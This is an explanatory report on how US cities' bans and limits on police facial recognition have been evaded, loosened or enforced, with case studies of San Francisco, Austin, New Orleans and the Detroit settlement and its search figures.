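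The exemption for unrequested results is reasonable, since detectives can't forget a name they receive by email, and few people would want police to ignore a lead on a murderer. But it also gives police a reason to arrange for results to be sent to them without a request.

### Searches by the police next door

MacMillan found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. Two San Francisco officers made at least five such requests in 2020 and 2021, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. Most went to a fusion centre, an office where several police agencies pool intelligence, and one went to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. The department said the requests were unauthorised and broke the city's ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department.

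Austin police received at least 13 facial recognition results between May 2022 and January 2024 from officers in Leander, a suburb whose police had a contract with Clearview AI. Austin's written rule was stricter than San Francisco's, because it banned "information obtained" from the technology and required the city manager's approval for emergency use. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times. In at least seven other cases it was unclear whether anyone had asked.

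San Francisco police disclosed their breaches, the five requests, in the annual report on surveillance technology that the city's ordinance requires. Austin's breaches became public because a reporter obtained police emails through records requests and confidential sources. San Francisco's lower number may therefore reflect only how much its police disclosed.

Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police also quietly got around the limits by sending neighbouring forces "be on the lookout" fliers with a suspect's picture, which some of those forces might then run through their own software. The department called this a conspiracy theory. In 2020, however, the regional fusion centre sent San Francisco police a facial recognition lead on a man they later charged with firing a gun. The police said they had not requested the lead and had identified him by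 other means. If so, the exemption probably covered it.

When Pittsburgh passed its ban on facial recognition in 2020, councillor Ricky Burgess warned that police could still run searches through the state government, and called the bill "window dressing". The Markup (2021) examined 17 local bans and the ways police said they could still use the technology.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition until 2022, but police had been using it for years anyway, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In 2022, at the mayor's request, the council replaced the ban with an ordinance allowing some searches. Agaro (2025), writing for the privacy group EPIC, describes these as searches in specific violent crime cases.

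For at least two years, police then received live facial recognition alerts, which the ordinance had not allowed. The alerts came from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer, which has about 5,000 cameras in the city, more than 200 of them able to recognise faces. It used its own watchlist, and an app sent possible matches to officers' phones, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). Bolts describes the arrangement with police as informal, so there may have been no contract for the council to examine.

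Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance, Biometric Update reported. The Washington Post had already been asking about them and published its investigation in May. The ordinance gave her grounds to suspend the alerts, but she probably acted because of the press attention. Project NOLA's founder says he had been open about the system from the start. If so, the two years of silence from the city's elected officials are harder to excuse.

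Kirkpatrick then asked the council to make live alerts legal. Her best examples were the search for ten men who escaped from the city jail in May, one of whom the cameras tracked, and the attack on Bourbon Street that January. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, she wanted the city to run its own system, with limits and without Project NOLA. The council postponed the proposal several times before its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, saying it needed further study.

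The old ordinance therefore survived, but its effect is uncertain. The ACLU said that emails released to an activist suggested officers were still using live recognition. In December 2025, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) said the collaboration had hit "a snag", not that it had ended.

### Federal agents on city streets

Even when local police obey a ban, it does not apply to federal officers. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches federal databases for the person's name and immigration status. According to an internal document that the site later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

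Under the US Constitution, cities and states cannot regulate how federal officers carry out federal duties. Portland can therefore ban its police and shopkeepers from using facial recognition, but not ICE agents working in the city.

Cities have more control over what their own officers contribute. The federal government generally cannot order local police to carry out its programmes, so a city can refuse to run searches for ICE or to hand over its images. But data can still reach ICE despite such a refusal. EFF says San Francisco's police have already given surveillance data to ICE in breach of California law. *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (48 Hills, 2026) cites reporting that out-of-state agencies had searched the city's licence plate data more than 1.6 million times, including at least 19 searches related to ICE. A police force could share face images in the same way.

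State law can also interfere with a city's limits on facial recognition. The sponsor of the New Orleans proposal said he wanted to study a new Louisiana law on federal immigration enforcement before going further. He may have been right to wait, because a city that builds a live face-matching network might have no power to keep federal agents from using it.

### Limits that lawmakers loosened

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later state law allowed it. The legislature passed such a law within a year. The law lets police use facial recognition for a set list of purposes, with software that has scored at least 98% for accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests. It forbids live tracking and arrests based on a match alone, and requires police to publish yearly figures. Vermont added an exception for child sexual exploitation cases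 in 2021, a year after its ban. California let its three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

A loosened rule can be easier to enforce than the ban it replaces. Virginia's ban gave outsiders no information to check, but the law that replaced it gives them accuracy scores and yearly totals. Europol's case is worse because lawmakers changed the law to accommodate an agency that had already broken it.

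San Francisco has kept its ban on facial recognition but weakened its surveillance law. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors vote on it, according to a city ordinance. Bultman (2026) explains in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the proposition also exempted police drones and cameras from the surveillance law. Because the ban is part of that law, the exemption may lead to a dispute about drones or cameras that can match faces.

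In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance to tidy up the city's code. It reduced audits of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford laboratory that used AI to look for redundant rules. One supervisor said she had needed a chatbot to understand the changes, according to Mission Local (2026). A breach could now go unnoticed for five years, and the police's own yearly reports are not a substitute for an outside check.

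San Francisco's facial recognition ban is still law, and a group is suing the city for breaking it. 48 Hills concluded that the ban had become ineffective, but this goes too far because its evidence is mostly about drones, plate readers and identity scanners in bars. The maker of the scanners says they do not use facial recognition data.

### Who can take San Francisco to court

Secure Justice, a group run by Brian Hofer, the former chair of Oakland's privacy commission, alleges in a 2024 lawsuit that San Francisco police broke the city's facial recognition ban many times in four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Biometric Update reported that police have admitted six breaches and blamed most of them on two officers. Secure Justice also says that the department failed for four years to submit 42 required policies on its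 surveillance tools.

San Francisco's ordinance lets private parties sue and recover their legal fees if they win, but they must first notify the city, which then has 30 days to correct the violation. That rule works well for a missing policy, which police can write, but poorly for a completed face search, which nobody can undo. The city could argue that disciplining the officer counts as a correction. A case that began two years earlier was still going on in July 2026.

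Supervisor Matt Dorsey wants to remove the financial consequences of breaking the law, and his proposal was still pending in July 2026. He says the right to legal fees encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits" that have already wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. EFF replies that the city spent about $70 million settling police misconduct claims between 2010 and 2023, and that residents without a lawyer cannot enforce the law. Dorsey is right that a city must pay to defend even weak claims. But the department faced no other penalty for these breaches, so his proposal would remove the only one.

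### The Detroit settlement

Detroit has limited police use of facial recognition but never banned it. Its police bought the software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved rules limiting it to violent crime and home invasion. Those rules treated a match as only a lead.

Facial recognition software wrongly matched Robert Williams, a Black man, to a still from a Shinola shop's camera after a theft there in 2018. Detectives then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft, and the employee picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020, and he later sued with the ACLU's help. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change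 its practices.

The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Its main rules are these:

- Police may search only a still image, and only to investigate robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must confirm a match before a detective receives it.
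- Detectives need independent evidence before they put a matched person in a photo line-up. A match and a line-up identification together are not enough for an arrest.
- Two commanding officers must approve the arrest in writing, and prosecutors must receive the search report if the case goes to charges.
- Other agencies may ask Detroit for a search only under a written agreement, for the same kinds of crime.
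- The board receives a report every week on searches, leads and violations.

The rule on line-ups matters most because it closes the gap that allowed police to arrest both Williams and Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant when they arrested her in 2023 under the earlier policy. A witness who picks out the matched person adds as little evidence as an officer who compares the two pictures, because the software chose that person for looking like the offender.

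The court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028. If police break a term, Williams's side can file a motion before the same judge instead of starting a new case. The city may not weaken the new protections during that time, and it must send any proposed change to the ACLU.

### Detroit's figures since the settlement

Detroit police publish the number of searches, so the effect is unusually easy to follow. The 2020 figure comes from BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The others come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) and its weekly reports for December 2025 and March 2026.

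| Period | Searches | Searches with a possible match or lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025, to 28 December | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 29 March | 1 | 1 |

Facial recognition searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, after falling by only 11% in the previous three years. The department credits the stricter rules. Cost is an unlikely explanation, because police say they have spent nothing on the technology since 2022 and still made 102 searches in 2023. The settlement is probably not the only cause, because the search forms attached to it have a revision date of December 2023, so police were already changing their procedures during the lawsuit.

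Detroit police's weekly reports show no searches in breach of policy in 2025 or early 2026, but the police compile those reports themselves. They can also ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for them, and say they include those requests in the reports. To check this, BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count. It was told the records would cost $1,000, and in spring 2026 it was still waiting for a narrower set.

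The agreement also required the department's Civil Rights Division to audit, within 180 days, every case since February 2017 in which a facial recognition lead came before an arrest or warrant. The division had to tell prosecutors about any arrest that lacked independent evidence. Police told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but did not provide a summary of its findings. The agreement's most obvious weakness is that it does not require them to publish one. The ACLU of Michigan knows of three wrongful arrests in Detroit, and the audit is the best chance of finding out whether there were others.

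### Whether a leaky ban still reduces use

The bans may have worked even if everything MacMillan found is true, because police may have run far fewer searches than they would have without a ban. Testing this properly would require counts of searches from before and after a ban, which neither San Francisco nor Austin has published. San Francisco's police said at the time of the vote that they were not using the technology, so the ban may have prevented future use more than it reduced existing use.

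Detroit offers a rough comparison. Its police made 115 searches in 2020, under rules that already excluded minor crime. San Francisco, a larger city, has admitted six requests in about four years. Even ten times that number would be only 15 a year, about an eighth of Detroit's total. Austin's 13 known results work out at about eight a year. Detroit has much more violent crime, and the San Francisco and Austin figures are minimums, but the gap is wide enough that the defenders are probably right about the numbers.

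Their argument leaves out the searches that still happen despite Austin's ban. When a Leander officer sent back a set of photographs, an Austin officer answered "That's him!", and police later charged the man with aggravated assault. In Detroit, two examiners and a supervisor would have had to agree on the match, and a detective would have needed other evidence before an arrest. A secret search skips these checks. The ban therefore probably protects most people in Austin but leaves a few suspects worse off than they would be in Detroit.

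### Coverage, records and a judge

Limits on facial recognition held better where they covered results from other agencies as well as a force's own software. Such a rule is not sufficient, since San Francisco and Austin both had one and officers there still asked other agencies to run searches. Without the rule, though, they could have made those requests openly.

Records mattered because they revealed breaches without press coverage. San Francisco's yearly report did this, and Detroit's weekly report can do it faster. Records also have to reach defendants, who have the strongest motive to object. MacMillan reports that prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants that software identified them, so someone police found through a forbidden search may never know to complain. New Jersey requires police or prosecutors to notify defendants, according to BridgeDetroit.

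A right to sue is most useful when it leads quickly to a judge who can order a remedy. San Francisco residents can sue, but they must first give notice, wait and then bring a new case, and the 2024 lawsuit shows how long that can take. Williams's lawyers can return to a judge who already knows the case, and the settlement terms are precise enough that a single document can show a breach.

Detroit's police may also have found their limit easier to keep because it still lets them search lawfully in a murder case. A detective in San Francisco has no lawful way to search, and so has more reason to ask a colleague in another town to run the search. This is hard to prove, but it would explain why the partial limit has had fewer known breaches than the total one.

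The court's power over Detroit ends in June 2028. From then on police can ask the Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules, and the board can agree.
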